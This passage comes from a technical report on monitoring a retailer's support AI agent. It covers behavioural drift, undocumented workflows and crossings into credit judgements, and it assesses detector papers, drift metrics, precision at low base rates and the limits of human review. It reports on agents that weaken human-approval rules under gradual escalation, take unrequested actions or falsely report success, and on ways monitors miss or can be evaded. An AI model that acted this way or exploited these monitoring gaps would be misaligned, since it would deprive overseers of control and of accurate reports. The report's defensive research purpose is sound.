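Zavrak cites two earlier detectors that work on the same kind of trace, one with a false-positive rate of 66.7% and the other with "up to 98% detection". The original papers give a different impression of both figures.

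In *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, Del Rosario (2026) trained a language model to recognise attacks that unfold over several steps. The model labelled 10 of the 15 harmless traces in the test "malicious" and the other five "suspicious". Counting only the "malicious" labels, the false positive rate was 66.7%, but with so few traces the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 85%. The model also missed 6 of the 15 attacks.

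When a harmless routine queried a database, created a PDF and emailed the report, the model labelled it data theft. It labelled the normal steps for testing and releasing software an attempt to gain extra privileges. Del Rosario estimates that about 90% of the training data concerned attacks, so the model had learned to treat almost any series of steps as a threat. Telling it that most business workflows are harmless, and giving it examples, changed none of the results. The same model correctly answered 74% of multiple-choice questions about security, which suggests that security knowledge is a poor guide to how well a model judges traces.

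The 98% comes from *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). Silent failures produce no error message. XGBoost correctly classified 98% of all traces, normal and abnormal, from a stock-market assistant. It caught 97% of the abnormal traces, and the published scores imply only one false alarm among about 270 normal ones. On a second system, which researched and wrote documents, it classified 95% of traces correctly.

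The results depend heavily on how Pathak and colleagues defined abnormal. They labelled a trace abnormal if it contained an error, departed from the path that an expert expected, or used any agent or tool more than once. A refund with a repeated order look-up therefore counts as abnormal, even if the customer gets the right amount. The numbers of tool calls and steps were among the features that most influenced the classifier, so part of its task was to learn the labelling rule about repetition. The paper also doesn't describe any step to prevent runs of the same request from appearing in both the training and test data, so some of the memorisation that Zavrak found may have raised the score.

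The 13 abnormal traces that XGBoost missed are the most relevant to the retailer. Pathak and colleagues found that missed cases tended to be short runs that, like the payment plan, left the expected path without repeating a step or causing an error. A method trained only on normal traces missed the same 13 and three more.

### Comparing detectors with a step count

Because failed runs are often longer, a detector may do little more than measure length. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) checked this on 660 runs by simulated airline and retail support agents. Counting steps gave an AUROC of 0.716, compared with 0.670 for a detector that looked for repeated cycles and 0.619 for one that looked for rare transitions between steps. A language model asked to judge the runs classified 99% of them as failures.

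Transcript length wasn't reliable either, since failed runs were longer than successful ones for the airline but slightly shorter for the retailer. In most failures the agent gave up before finishing, which doesn't necessarily leave an unusual sequence. The best detector scored 0.787, but it used the model's internal activity, which a retailer that buys access to a model normally can't see.

These are failures rather than undocumented workflows, so the scores don't carry over directly, but the comparison with a simple count still applies. In the retailer's case, a refund with a double read and the payment-plan run both have five calls, so a detector that separates them must be using something other than the number of calls.

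### Estimating how much is still unseen

Any detector that learns from history will keep meeting new sequences, and the retailer can estimate how often. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the number of sequences that have occurred exactly once. Suppose the retailer has 10,000 runs, and 400 of them have a sequence that no other run shares. The probability that the next run will be new is about

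400 / 10,000 = 0.04

If we remove one of the 10,000 runs at random, there is a 4% chance that its sequence doesn't appear among the remaining 9,999, because 400 of the runs have a sequence that occurs only once. The next run should have roughly the same chance of showing a sequence not yet seen. This calculation comes from general statistics and is an illustration, since none of these studies of agents uses it.

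If the retailer's agent handles 500 conversations a day, staff can expect about 20 new sequences a day at first. The rate will fall slowly as they add these to the history. It also depends on what counts as the same sequence: if the retailer treats repeated look-ups as one, many one-off sequences will merge. If 150 one-off sequences remained, the estimate would be 1.5% of conversations, or seven to eight new sequences a day.

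The estimate assumes that future runs come from the same mix of customers, requests, tools and models as past ones, and that the runs don't influence each other. A new model, a Christmas sale or a new returns policy can suddenly make it wrong. If the retailer expects about 40 new sequences in the next 1,000 runs and sees 120, something has probably changed, although detecting gradual changes over months requires other methods. The estimate also doesn't show how many of the new sequences matter. All 40 could be harmless, or one could include the first payment plan.

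### Attacks and innocent new workflows

Most research on unusual agent behaviour concerns attacks or failures. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* compares nine anomaly detectors: five for safety risks, two for failed runs and two for both. None is designed to find legitimate work that nobody has documented.

Suppose a customer asks where a parcel is. The agent runs `verify_identity`, `read_order` and `send_message`, and answers correctly. This workflow isn't in the retailer's documentation, so it is an undocumented composition, and its fitness is 0.83. Nobody has attacked the agent, and no new rules apply. A detector of undocumented compositions should still report this run, though an attack detector should ignore it.

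High scores on attacks therefore don't show that a detector suits the retailer. In the tests of *TraceAegis*, every new sequence was malicious, so a detector that flagged everything new would have scored very well on that half of the abnormal runs. It would probably flag the parcel enquiry too. The information that helps detect attacks may also differ from the information that helps detect undocumented workflows. The attacks in RAS-Eval mostly changed what passed through the tools, not which tools were used, which explains why tool names helped so little. An undocumented workflow often changes which tools are used instead, and the payment plan is visible from the tool names even if every message looks ordinary.

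The retailer could run a more suitable test by leaving whole workflows out of the history. It would build the profile from refunds and fraud checks, then test it on parcel enquiries, payment plans, repeated look-ups and simulated attacks, and count the alerts for each group separately. A detector that flagged parcel enquiries and payment plans equally often would be working correctly, because both are undocumented.

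Staff would then need to tell them apart, which they could do with the three questions about credit judgements. The answers are all no for the parcel enquiry, so an employee can add the workflow to the documentation. They are all yes for the payment plan, so a lawyer should see the run before anyone documents it.

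## Measuring gradual change over many runs

A detector that examines one run at a time can miss a change spread over hundreds of them. Suppose that in March the support agent reads payment histories only when a customer asks to pay by invoice, and only to look for fraud. Then several things happen:

- In April, the agent starts saving notes about late payers to its memory.
- In May, the model's developer releases an update, and the agent begins to read payment histories in some refund conversations too.
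- In June, the retailer has a sale on refrigerators, and more customers ask to pay later.
- In July, employees have approved so many instalment offers that they stop reading them closely.

By August, the agent routinely judges customers' ability to pay. A reviewer who compares an August run with a few from July will find nothing unusual, and the August run will also match a profile learned from recent history. This is behavioural drift, a gradual change in how an agent acts over many runs. To detect it, the retailer has to compare groups of runs.

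### Comparing shares of tool calls

A simple comparison uses the share of calls that goes to each tool. Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the current shares, *p*, have moved from the baseline shares, *q*:

D(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ)

Suppose the retailer tracks three tools, and reads of payment histories rise from 10% of their calls to 30%:

| Tool | Baseline share | Current share | Contribution |
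|---|---|---|---|
| `read_order` | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.7) = −0.17 |
| `issue_refund` | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 × ln(1) = 0 |
| `read_payment_history` | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 × ln(3) = 0.33 |

The total is about 0.16 nats (using natural logarithms), or 0.23 bits (using base 2). It would be zero if the shares had not changed. It also measures how quickly evidence of the change accumulates. If calls are independent, each one multiplies the odds favouring the new shares over the old by about e^0.16, or 1.17, on average, so twenty calls typically multiply them by about 25.

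The direction of the comparison matters, since swapping *p* and *q* in this example gives 0.13. The divergence also becomes infinite if the agent calls a tool missing from the baseline, because the formula then divides by zero. The first call to `offer_payment_plan` would do this, since the documented workflows never use it. The usual remedy is to give every tool a small share in the baseline, as if the agent had already called it once or twice.

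Each tool's share of calls doesn't show the order in which the agent called the tools. If the agent began to run `read_order`, `issue_refund`, `verify_identity`, `send_message`, it would be issuing refunds before verifying customers' identities. Each tool would still make up a quarter of the calls, as in the documented refund, so the divergence would be zero.

Counting pairs of consecutive calls partly fixes this. The documented refund has three pairs, and only one of them, `read_order` followed by `issue_refund`, appears in the new order. But pair counts can miss a connection that spans more than two calls. Suppose half the runs go from `read_order` through `send_message` to `offer_payment_plan`, and the other half go from `read_payment_history` through `send_message` to `issue_refund`. If the agent swaps the two endings, every payment plan offer now comes after the agent reads a payment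 history, yet the pair counts stay the same. Counting groups of three consecutive calls would reveal the swap, but six tools allow 216 such groups, so the retailer would need many more runs to estimate each group's share.

Counting tools or sequences does not reveal the misused fraud check. The retailer could instead have a classifier label the reason for each refusal and track the share labelled "ability to pay". Over many runs, this can work even if individual labels are unreliable. A rise from 3% to 15% suggests a real change if the classifier makes mistakes at the same rate throughout.

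### Windows, thresholds and delay

The retailer calculates the current shares from a window, such as the latest 200 calls. These shares vary by chance even if the agent hasn't changed, so the retailer needs an alarm threshold. It can simulate thousands of windows using the baseline shares and set the threshold at the divergence that only 0.5% of them exceed.

For the three-tool baseline, a standard statistical approximation gives the thresholds below. The delay assumes a sudden change to the new shares and ignores random variation.

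| Window | Threshold | Calls before the alarm | Detects a rise from 10% to 16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 calls | 0.026 nats | About 75 | Not reliably |
| 1,000 calls | 0.005 nats | About 160 | Yes |

A short window detects a large change faster because new calls fill it sooner, but a long window has less random variation and can detect a smaller change. At 1,000 calls a day, the delay lasts hours with either window. An agent that makes 20 calls a week would need eight weeks to make 160 calls, and every customer in that period would already have received a decision.

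The simulation treats calls as independent draws, but within a run, one call often leads to the next. Resampling whole conversations from the baseline period would give a more realistic threshold.

The choice of baseline matters even more for slow changes. Suppose the share of payment-history reads rises by two percentage points a month, from 10% to 30% over ten months, while reads of orders fall by the same amount. If the retailer compares each month with the one before, the divergence never exceeds about 0.002 nats, which is below both thresholds, but if it compares the last month with the original one, the divergence is 0.16 nats. A baseline that updates automatically can therefore hide the drift the retailer wants to find. The retailer should keep a fixed, approved baseline and change it only after someone has reviewed the new behaviour.

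### Scores that combine several measures

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes an Agent Stability Index that combines 12 measures, each scaled so that 1 means perfectly stable. Consistency of answers and reasoning makes up 30% of the index, tool use 25%, coordination between agents 25%, and behavioural limits (such as error patterns and how often people have to intervene) 20%. The tool-use part separately measures each tool's share of use, the order in which tools are used and their arguments, so it would register the refund that came before the identity check.

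The index compares windows of 50 interactions with the first 20 and raises an alarm when it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row. A baseline of 20 interactions is so small that a legitimate workflow accounting for 2% of runs would be missing from it about two-thirds of the time.

The weights create a larger problem for the retailer. If all three tool-use measures fell to zero while every other measure stayed perfect, the index would be exactly 0.75, which is not below the threshold. A complete change in how the agent used its tools would therefore not raise an alarm by itself. The retailer would do better to set a separate threshold for each measure.

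Rath's figures on drift come from a simulation of 847 workflows, not from deployed agents. The index first fell below 0.85 after a median of 73 interactions, and drifting systems completed 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones. Rath suggests that drift occurs because old information clutters the agent's context, inputs become increasingly unlike its training data, and its own earlier outputs influence later ones. These explanations are plausible, but a simulation can't establish how often each applies in practice.

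Some later papers treat the study as stronger evidence than that. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, cites it as showing that agents measurably degrade. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, correctly describe the workflows as simulated, but their conclusion cites Rath's results to support calling degradation "empirically observed". Rath's occasional references to "our data" may have encouraged this reading. A retailer shouldn't use the figure of 73 interactions to decide how often to check its agent.

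### A monitor with two channels

Marín and Chaudhary's system, RiskGate, calculates Kullback-Leibler divergence separately for transaction outcomes, over a window of 300, and for tool calls, over a window of 200. It sets each threshold from 5,000 simulated windows. Either channel can raise an alarm, so the system splits its allowed false-alarm rate of 1% equally between them.

In one worked example, an attacker has an agent make five transfers of $4,800 to the same destination, each just below the $5,000 limit that requires a second approval. Before the attack, 70% of the agent's calls were balance checks, 20% were transfers and 10% were account management. After four transfers, the divergence is only about 0.002 bits, far below the threshold of 0.085, because a few extra transfers barely change these shares. A separate sequence rule adds up the amounts and blocks the fifth transfer. The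 retailer likewise needs path rules to catch a single harmful run and drift measures to catch changes across many runs.

In another example, an agent that pre-approves loans gradually raises its refusal rate for a minority group from 12% to 38% over 500 applications, while the rate for everyone else stays at 12%. The divergence in its actions hardly changes. Monitoring the gap between the groups directly prompts action at application 300, about 108 applications before a conventional significance test would have detected the gap. This is a good reason to track decisions by customer group once an agent has anything to do with credit.

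RiskGate also combines its measures into one health score and extends the recent trend to predict when the score will reach zero. In the loan example, it predicts that the score will reach zero at about application 1,519, but the gap between the groups would exceed its permitted limit at about application 481. The healthy measures offset the failing one in the combined score, as they can in Rath's index. RiskGate partly avoids this problem by also tracking the worst measure.

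These are calculations with assumed inputs. Marín and Chaudhary report no measured detection rates, false-positive rates or delays, so RiskGate is evidence only that such a monitor can be built. The penalties used to adjust its thresholds also need testing. The component that makes the adjustments receives a penalty of 2 for a false alarm and 1 for a missed anomaly. Marín and Chaudhary describe the design as cautious, but these penalties would tend to favour higher thresholds and more misses. If employees routinely dismissed alerts about payment plans, the thresholds could rise as the drift increased.

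### A limit on expected drift

Bhardwaj's approach tries to correct drift as well as measure it. A behavioural contract lists hard rules that the agent must never break and soft rules that it may break briefly if it recovers. The drift score combines broken rules with changes in the agent's actions:

*D* = 0.6 × (weighted share of rules broken) + 0.4 × (change in the distribution of actions)

The second part uses Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each set of shares with the average of the two. Measured in bits, it lies between 0 and 1, even when a tool is new.

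Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, set out the full mathematical model. The score changes over time according to

d*D* = (α − γ*D*) d*t* + σ d*W*

Here α is the rate at which drift builds up, γ is the strength of recovery, and the last term adds random noise of size σ. Recovery removes more as the score *D* rises, so drift and recovery balance when α = γ*D*, which makes the expected long-run score α/γ. If drift adds 0.02 per step and recovery removes 10% of the current score, the score settles at around 0.2.

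This "drift bound" is an average, so individual scores can exceed it. Under this model, with σ = 0.03, the probability of a score above 0.4 in this example is at most about 1.2%. But the result assumes that α, γ and σ stay constant, that recovery grows in proportion to the score, and that the noise is purely random. A model update could suddenly double α and raise the expected score to 0.4.

Bhardwaj reports that drift stayed below 0.27 in tests covering 1,980 sessions with seven models. The tests measured drift within extended sessions, so they don't show how much an agent drifts over months of customer use and updates.

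The retailer's problem would also barely raise the drift score. The increase in payment-history reads from 10% to 30% gives a Jensen-Shannon divergence of about 0.05 bits. If no written rule forbids the extra reads, the drift score is 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02, far below 0.27. Recovery responds to broken soft rules, so it would not correct the change either. The contract helps only if someone has already written a rule about credit judgements that software can check.

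### Small steps in a shared workspace

*Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that agents accept harmful changes after a series of ordinary steps. Its benchmark has 157 chains of requests, each up to 20 turns long, in a simulated office where files persist from one turn to the next. Most chains start with harmless work and later include a request that would make a file unsafe.

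In one chain, the agent maintains a file of rules for releasing software. The user asks it to explain the rules, then to raise a testing requirement from 80% to 90%, and then to find what is delaying an urgent release. Finally, the user asks it to weaken or remove the requirement for human approval. The test counts a failure only if the file changes in that unsafe way, regardless of what the agent writes in its reply.

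Across nine models, 44.4% of the scored cases ended in an unsafe file. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, 20.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the highest, 92.9%. Harmful requests succeeded less often in the first turn than after some harmless work, and they succeeded most often in turns 3 to 10. GPT-5.3 Codex failed in 23.1% of cases overall but in 72% of the chains that escalated slowly.

The chains differ in content as well as timing, so gradual escalation may not explain the whole gap. A user also pushes the agent towards each unsafe change within a single conversation, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an agent drifts by itself over many runs. It does show that a history of legitimate edits doesn't guarantee the next edit will be legitimate.

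Bisconti and colleagues save every file before and after each turn, so they can compare the final state with the original as well as with the previous step. If the support agent can edit its own notes or instructions, the retailer should likewise compare them with the last version that somebody approved. The current version may differ from yesterday's by only one reasonable sentence, even though the approved version contains nothing about late payers.

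### Has the agent changed, or have its customers?

A rise in payment-history reads doesn't by itself mean that the agent behaves differently. Suppose the agent handled 1,000 conversations in April and read the payment history in 10% of them. In June the figure is 30%, which could have come about in either of these ways:

| Month | Refund requests | Histories read for refunds | Invoice requests | Histories read for invoices | Overall |
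|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 900 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 10% |
| June, if customers changed | 700 | 0 | 300 | 300 | 30% |
| June, if the agent changed | 900 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 30% |

In the second row, the agent follows the documented fraud check for more customers. In the third, it has started looking into the finances of people who only want a refund. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) draws a similar distinction between environmental drift, when operating conditions leave the certified range, and generative drift, when the model produces new kinds of plans.

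Sorting runs by type of request separates the two cases here, but it works less well if requests change within a type. June's refund requests might more often mention money problems, for example. Replaying old tasks avoids this difficulty because it holds the requests constant. The retailer gives April's customer messages to the June agent and compares the results with April's. If it has also kept a working snapshot of the April agent, it can run that on June's messages. The results might be:

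| Share of runs that read the payment history | April's requests | June's requests |
|---|---|---|
| April agent | 10% | 14% |
| June agent | 20% | 30% |

Changing only the agent adds ten percentage points, and changing only the requests adds four. The other six come from the two changes together, which the retailer would miss if it looked for a single cause. Perhaps June's customers mention money more often, and only the June agent responds by checking their payments.

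With 200 separate conversations per version, a gap as large as 10% versus 20% would appear by chance less than 1% of the time if the two versions behaved the same. Repeating one conversation 200 times would give a precise estimate for that conversation only.

During a replay, the tools must run on a copy of the retailer's systems, or the test will issue real refunds. Saved tool responses may not be enough, because the June agent may request something the April agent never did. A customer's second message depends on the agent's first reply, so a long conversation needs a simulated customer, whose behaviour must stay the same in every test. Bisconti and colleagues avoid some of these problems by fixing the user's messages in advance and starting every run from a fresh copy of the same files.

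The model's developer may also have withdrawn the April version. The retailer can still detect a change in the agent by running the June agent on April's requests and comparing the new traces with the old ones, but it can't test how the April agent would handle June's requests. If data protection rules require the retailer to delete April's messages, it can write a fixed set of artificial requests and run them every week, adding new ones as customers' needs change.

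If the agent has changed, the retailer can restore an earlier version while it investigates, but this won't help if the retailer's customers have changed, because even an unchanged agent may now be doing work that nobody assessed. Runtime assurance means checking during operation that a system stays within its approved limits, and acting when it doesn't. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the version of this idea in the safety standard ISO 21448, which involves defining the conditions in which a system may operate, detecting when it has left them, and switching to a safe fallback.

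For the retailer, those conditions could include the kinds of request it has tested and the range of payment-history reads it expects for each. As the fallback, an employee could handle requests for more time to pay, while ordinary refunds continue. This would protect customers before the retailer has finished its replays or decided whether the drift amounts to a substantial modification.

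## How accurate detection is and what follows an alert

A detector can catch nearly every credit judgement and still be wrong most of the times it raises an alert, because real events are rare. Suppose the retailer has grown and its support agent now completes 10,000 runs a day, ten of which contain a domain crossing. The detector catches 95% of the crossings. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless runs it flags, is 2%. On an average day, this gives:

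- Correct alerts: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- False alerts: 9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 200
- Precision: 9.5 / (9.5 + 200) ≈ 4.5%

In general, if π is the share of runs that contain a real event, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate,

precision = π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*)

When π is small, *f* matters far more than *d*. Catching every crossing would raise precision only to 4.8%, while reducing the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to nearly 49%:

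| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | Correct alerts a day | Precision | Reading time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 9.5 | 4.5% | 17.4 hours |
| 0.5% | 50 | 9.5 | 16% | 5 hours |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9.5 | 49% | 1.6 hours |

Precision doesn't depend on the number of runs. With 500 conversations a day and the 2% rate, staff would read about ten false alerts a day and find a real crossing roughly every two days.

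*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) measures this effect in detectors that look for attacks in records of tool calls. One detector had an AUROC of 0.88, but only 7.6% of its alerts would be correct if 2% of runs were attacked. If 0.1% of runs were attacked, as in the retailer's example, only 0.4% of its alerts would be correct.

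Claims about "realistic" rates of misbehaviour need checking, because the share of alerts that are correct depends on the rate. *StepShield* (2026) reports that 60% of its best detector's alerts would be correct at a misbehaviour rate of 8.1%, which it describes as realistic. If misbehaviour occurred in one run in a thousand, 1.7% of the same detector's alerts would be correct.

### Staff time and automatic blocking

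At the 2% rate, two employees working eight hours each couldn't read all of a day's alerts, and more than nine in ten of the cases they did read would be harmless. If the detector blocked runs automatically, it would wrongly stop about 21 customers for every credit judgement it prevented. Automatic blocking would be worthwhile only if a credit judgement did more than 21 times as much harm as a wrongful block. At the 0.1% rate, the detector would wrongly stop about one customer for every credit judgement it prevented.

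The retailer can raise the share of alerts that are correct by applying the detector only where crossings are likely. Suppose that in 40 runs a day the agent reads a payment history and then proposes a payment plan, and that these runs include eight of the ten crossings. On these runs, the original detector would produce an average of 7.6 correct alerts a day and fewer than one false alert, a precision of 92%. The other two crossings, perhaps misused fraud checks, would need a different method.

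A second check can also reduce the number of alerts staff have to read. If a language model reviewed the 209 daily alerts and kept 90% of the correct ones but only 10% of the false ones, staff would get about 29 alerts, 30% of them correct. This assumes the second check doesn't repeat the mistakes of the first. The remaining false alerts may be the hardest to dismiss.

Setting a stricter threshold is simpler but can stop a detector from raising any alerts. *PrefixGuard* (2026) describes a system that warns when an agent's run is likely to fail. With its threshold set to allow false alarms on about 10% of successful runs, 25 of the 48 trained versions raised no alerts on any test run.

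Even an imprecise detector can help staff choose what to read. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested a detector on simulated customer service runs. It flagged 10% of the runs and found 72% of those in which the agent had wrongly reported success. Half its alerts were false, so the paper recommends using it to select runs for human review and advises against letting it act alone. Those figures imply that about 7% of the runs contained such an error, and errors that common are much easier to find than the retailer's crossings.

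### What test scores leave out

Even confirming that a detector has a false-positive rate of 0.1% is hard. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues trained flagged none of 825 harmless runs, but its true rate could still have been about 0.4%. At that rate, with one crossing per thousand runs, only about one alert in six would be correct. The retailer would need roughly 3,000 harmless runs without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.1%.

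Published tests rarely come close to these conditions. In the evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test runs, and none of the studies varied that share. A precision score from such a test is a poor guide to the precision to expect at a company where one run in a thousand is a problem.

A detector trained on synthetic runs may also learn how a language model wrote them. Abbasi and colleagues used AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic runs unrelated to Rath's study of the same name. The string "2026" appeared in 74% of its benign training runs but in under 5% of the attacked ones. A detector trained on the text of the runs was nearly perfect on AgentDrift but close to chance on a second benchmark, AgentDojo. None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo.

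Test runs can also resemble training runs too closely, as Zavrak found when sessions from the same task appeared in both. New tools expose this weakness. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all tool names from one detector, to simulate tools it had never seen, its false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 74%. The retailer could have a milder version of this problem whenever it connects a new tool, which is also when new combinations are most likely.

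Precision also depends on which harmless runs are included. The detector with 7.6% precision would have 11.7% if all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all deliberately difficult. Innocent new workflows, such as the retailer's parcel enquiries, are probably more like the difficult runs.

Most of these tests also measure how well detectors find attacks, and a detector that does well on attacks may not do as well on the events this report covers. Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta that uses a language model to check whether the agent's latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. Unlike the trained detectors, it worked well on AgentDojo. But it probably wouldn't flag the payment plan, because the customer asked to pay later and the agent is helping them do so. All these results could be worse if an agent or an outsider deliberately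 tried to evade the detector.

### No benchmark tests domain crossings directly

No published benchmark appears to test whether a detector can recognise when an agent enters another regulated domain. Several test something close to it.

Cao and colleagues' tasks are probably the closest to this problem, because the agents overstep without an attacker and each fault is linked to laws it might concern. However, the benchmark scores agents, not detectors, and a language model matched the faults to the laws. Human auditors checked 20 of the tasks and judged the permitted route workable in only 14.

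*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested customer service agents in banking, insurance, healthcare and three other regulated domains, scoring the result and the procedure separately. Of 840 runs, 69% reached the right result but only 14% also followed the required procedure. For example, an agent could file a bank dispute correctly without giving the customer a legally required notice.

A language model judged the parts of the procedure that required interpretation. An expert also reviewed 120 runs and disagreed with about 30% of the model's pass verdicts but only 5% of its fail verdicts. The researchers had used these runs to refine the judge, so it could be less accurate on new ones. Software engineers, not lawyers, reviewed how the rules applied. They settled disagreements by discussion and vote, so the published labels don't show which rules were hard to agree on.

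In *Evaluating Implicit Regulatory Compliance in LLM Tool Invocation via Logic-Guided Synthesis*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) give models 240 programming tasks with compliance rules that the request doesn't mention. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) checks whether agents break EU law when given ordinary requests, but it doesn't cover multi-step runs. Both benchmarks, like CXBench, fix the relevant rules before the agent starts, so they don't test for crossings.

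### What a labelled test would need

A suitable test would give the detector a written baseline along with each trace, since the same run can be acceptable for one agent and a crossing for another. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell and Harley, 2026) uses a related design for security-testing agents. Each agent gets the same objective in the same environment twice, once with a written limit on its scope and once without. A test for domain crossings could pair the payment-plan run with two sets of documentation, one for a refund agent and one for an approved credit agent. A detector that flagged the run in both cases would be reacting only to the subject of payment.

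Other pairs should have the same documentation and tool sequence but different purposes, such as a genuine fraud check and a fraud check used to judge solvency. The test would also need harmless new workflows, like the parcel enquiry.

The test agents' prompts need careful wording. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) warns that stating the permitted scope in a prompt lets an agent match its actions to that text instead of inferring the limits from the task. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that removing the sentence about scope raised the rate of unrequested actions from 0.0% to 17.1% in one coding agent, Claude Code. If every prompt in the retailer's test said "do not assess credit", the agent might produce too few crossings to test a detector.

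Two lawyers should label each run separately, with help from someone who knows the retailer's business, and the published results should include how often they disagreed. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) points out that one tool call can serve several purposes, so a label should allow more than one domain. Runs that the lawyers still dispute after discussion should form a separate group, because there is no agreed label to score the detector against.

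Small labelling errors matter when events are rare. Suppose a day's traffic contains about 10,000 harmless runs and ten real crossings. A reviewer who wrongly marked 1% of the harmless runs as crossings would produce about 100 false crossings. A second reviewer should therefore check every run that the first marks as a crossing.

About 200 crossings would be enough to estimate a 95% detection rate to within three percentage points. The test would also need several thousand harmless runs, and its results should include precision at several event rates. The lawyers should mark the earliest step at which the evidence was sufficient, to show whether a detector could have acted before the customer received a decision.

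### Little research connects regulation with monitoring

The lack of a benchmark reflects a wider shortage of monitors in research on regulation. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 262 papers on checking systems that act over several steps, published between 2019 and March 2026. It assigned each paper one main subject, which was regulation for 35 of them. Only six of those 35 contributed a runtime monitor, meaning software that observes a system while it works. Most of the others analysed rules or set out structured arguments that a system is safe.

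More than six monitors may be able to help with compliance. The review found 58 papers with runtime monitors but classed 32 of them under safety, and some of those monitors might also detect breaches of regulation. One person selected the papers, and the review didn't assess their quality. Of the 35 papers in the regulatory group, the review found 29 only in the IEEE Xplore database.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reached a similar conclusion by asking practitioners. Its report AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), draws on three workshops with more than 250 participants and a review of 87 papers. Participants reported a lack of trusted standards for monitoring methods and of reliable reference data for judging whether an output was right. They also had trouble collecting logs from systems spread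 across different infrastructure.

Compliance monitoring received relatively little attention in both the workshops and the papers. The difficulties people raised with it were mostly about what to monitor, whereas they were more concerned with how to monitor whether a system still works as intended. The retailer has the same difficulty with compliance, since its software can easily record a refusal, but someone first has to decide which refusals count as credit judgements.

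One participant also found it unclear what an organisation should do after detecting an anomaly. The workshops took place in spring 2025 and the literature review ended that June, so the findings may miss recent progress. The findings are also opinions rather than measurements of how well monitoring works.

### How much checking an action needs

The retailer can't give every action the same attention. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, written with contributors from companies, universities and civil society groups, proposes three factors for deciding how strong the checks should be:

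- Stakes: how serious the consequences of a failure could be.
- Reversibility: how easily someone could undo the action.
- Affordances: what the agent's design lets it do, such as choosing its own tools or remembering past sessions.

The report counts work in a regulated high-risk domain as high stakes, along with access to sensitive personal and financial data. It lists payments and sent messages among the irreversible actions. The support agent chooses its own tools and may have a long-term memory, so its affordances also call for strong checks. Applied to the retailer's tools, these factors suggest something like this:

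| Action | Why it matters | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| `read_order` | Changes nothing | Log review |
| `read_payment_history` | Exposes financial data that can influence later steps | Record it and use it in later checks |
| `issue_refund` | Money may be hard to recover | Check the amount and order first |
| `offer_payment_plan` | May involve a credit assessment | Hold unusual cases for an employee |
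| `send_message` | The customer can't unread it | Check refusals and promises first |

Partnership on AI recommends checks before actions, during them and across several steps, because no single check catches every failure. It also warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, which is another reason to keep the most expensive checks for offers and refusals and use log review for repeated look-ups.

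### How well people review what agents do

Human review is the usual remedy for an imprecise detector, but people also miss dangerous actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who used a coding agent that asked permission before acting. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped only 13.6% of these commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more requests.

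An automated check stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic used the study to support making that check the default in its product. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and they were answering routine requests, whereas someone reviewing an alert already knows that something looked suspicious. The exact rates may not apply to the retailer, but the decline over a session is a reason to worry about giving two employees 209 alerts a day.

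The same problem appears in ordinary use. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, though most are probably harmless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the loss of attention "approval fatigue". But users reject 39% of whole plans the agent presents. Plans may need more correction, but people may also pay more attention to a few substantial decisions than to many small ones. An employee at the retailer should therefore see the whole payment-plan case once, without approving each of its five calls.

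*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. The developers set limits beforehand, planned work with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results. They also took shortcuts, such as treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. A support employee might similarly take a satisfied customer as proof that a payment plan was appropriate. The study is small, and 12 of the developers worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also work.

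Kaptein and colleagues warn that sending every action to a person for review technically meets the EU AI Act's human oversight requirement but defeats its purpose. Any crossings that reviewers miss also add to those the detector misses. If employees recognised half of the 9.5 real crossings flagged each day, the retailer would identify fewer than five of the ten that occur, even though its detector flags 95% of them.

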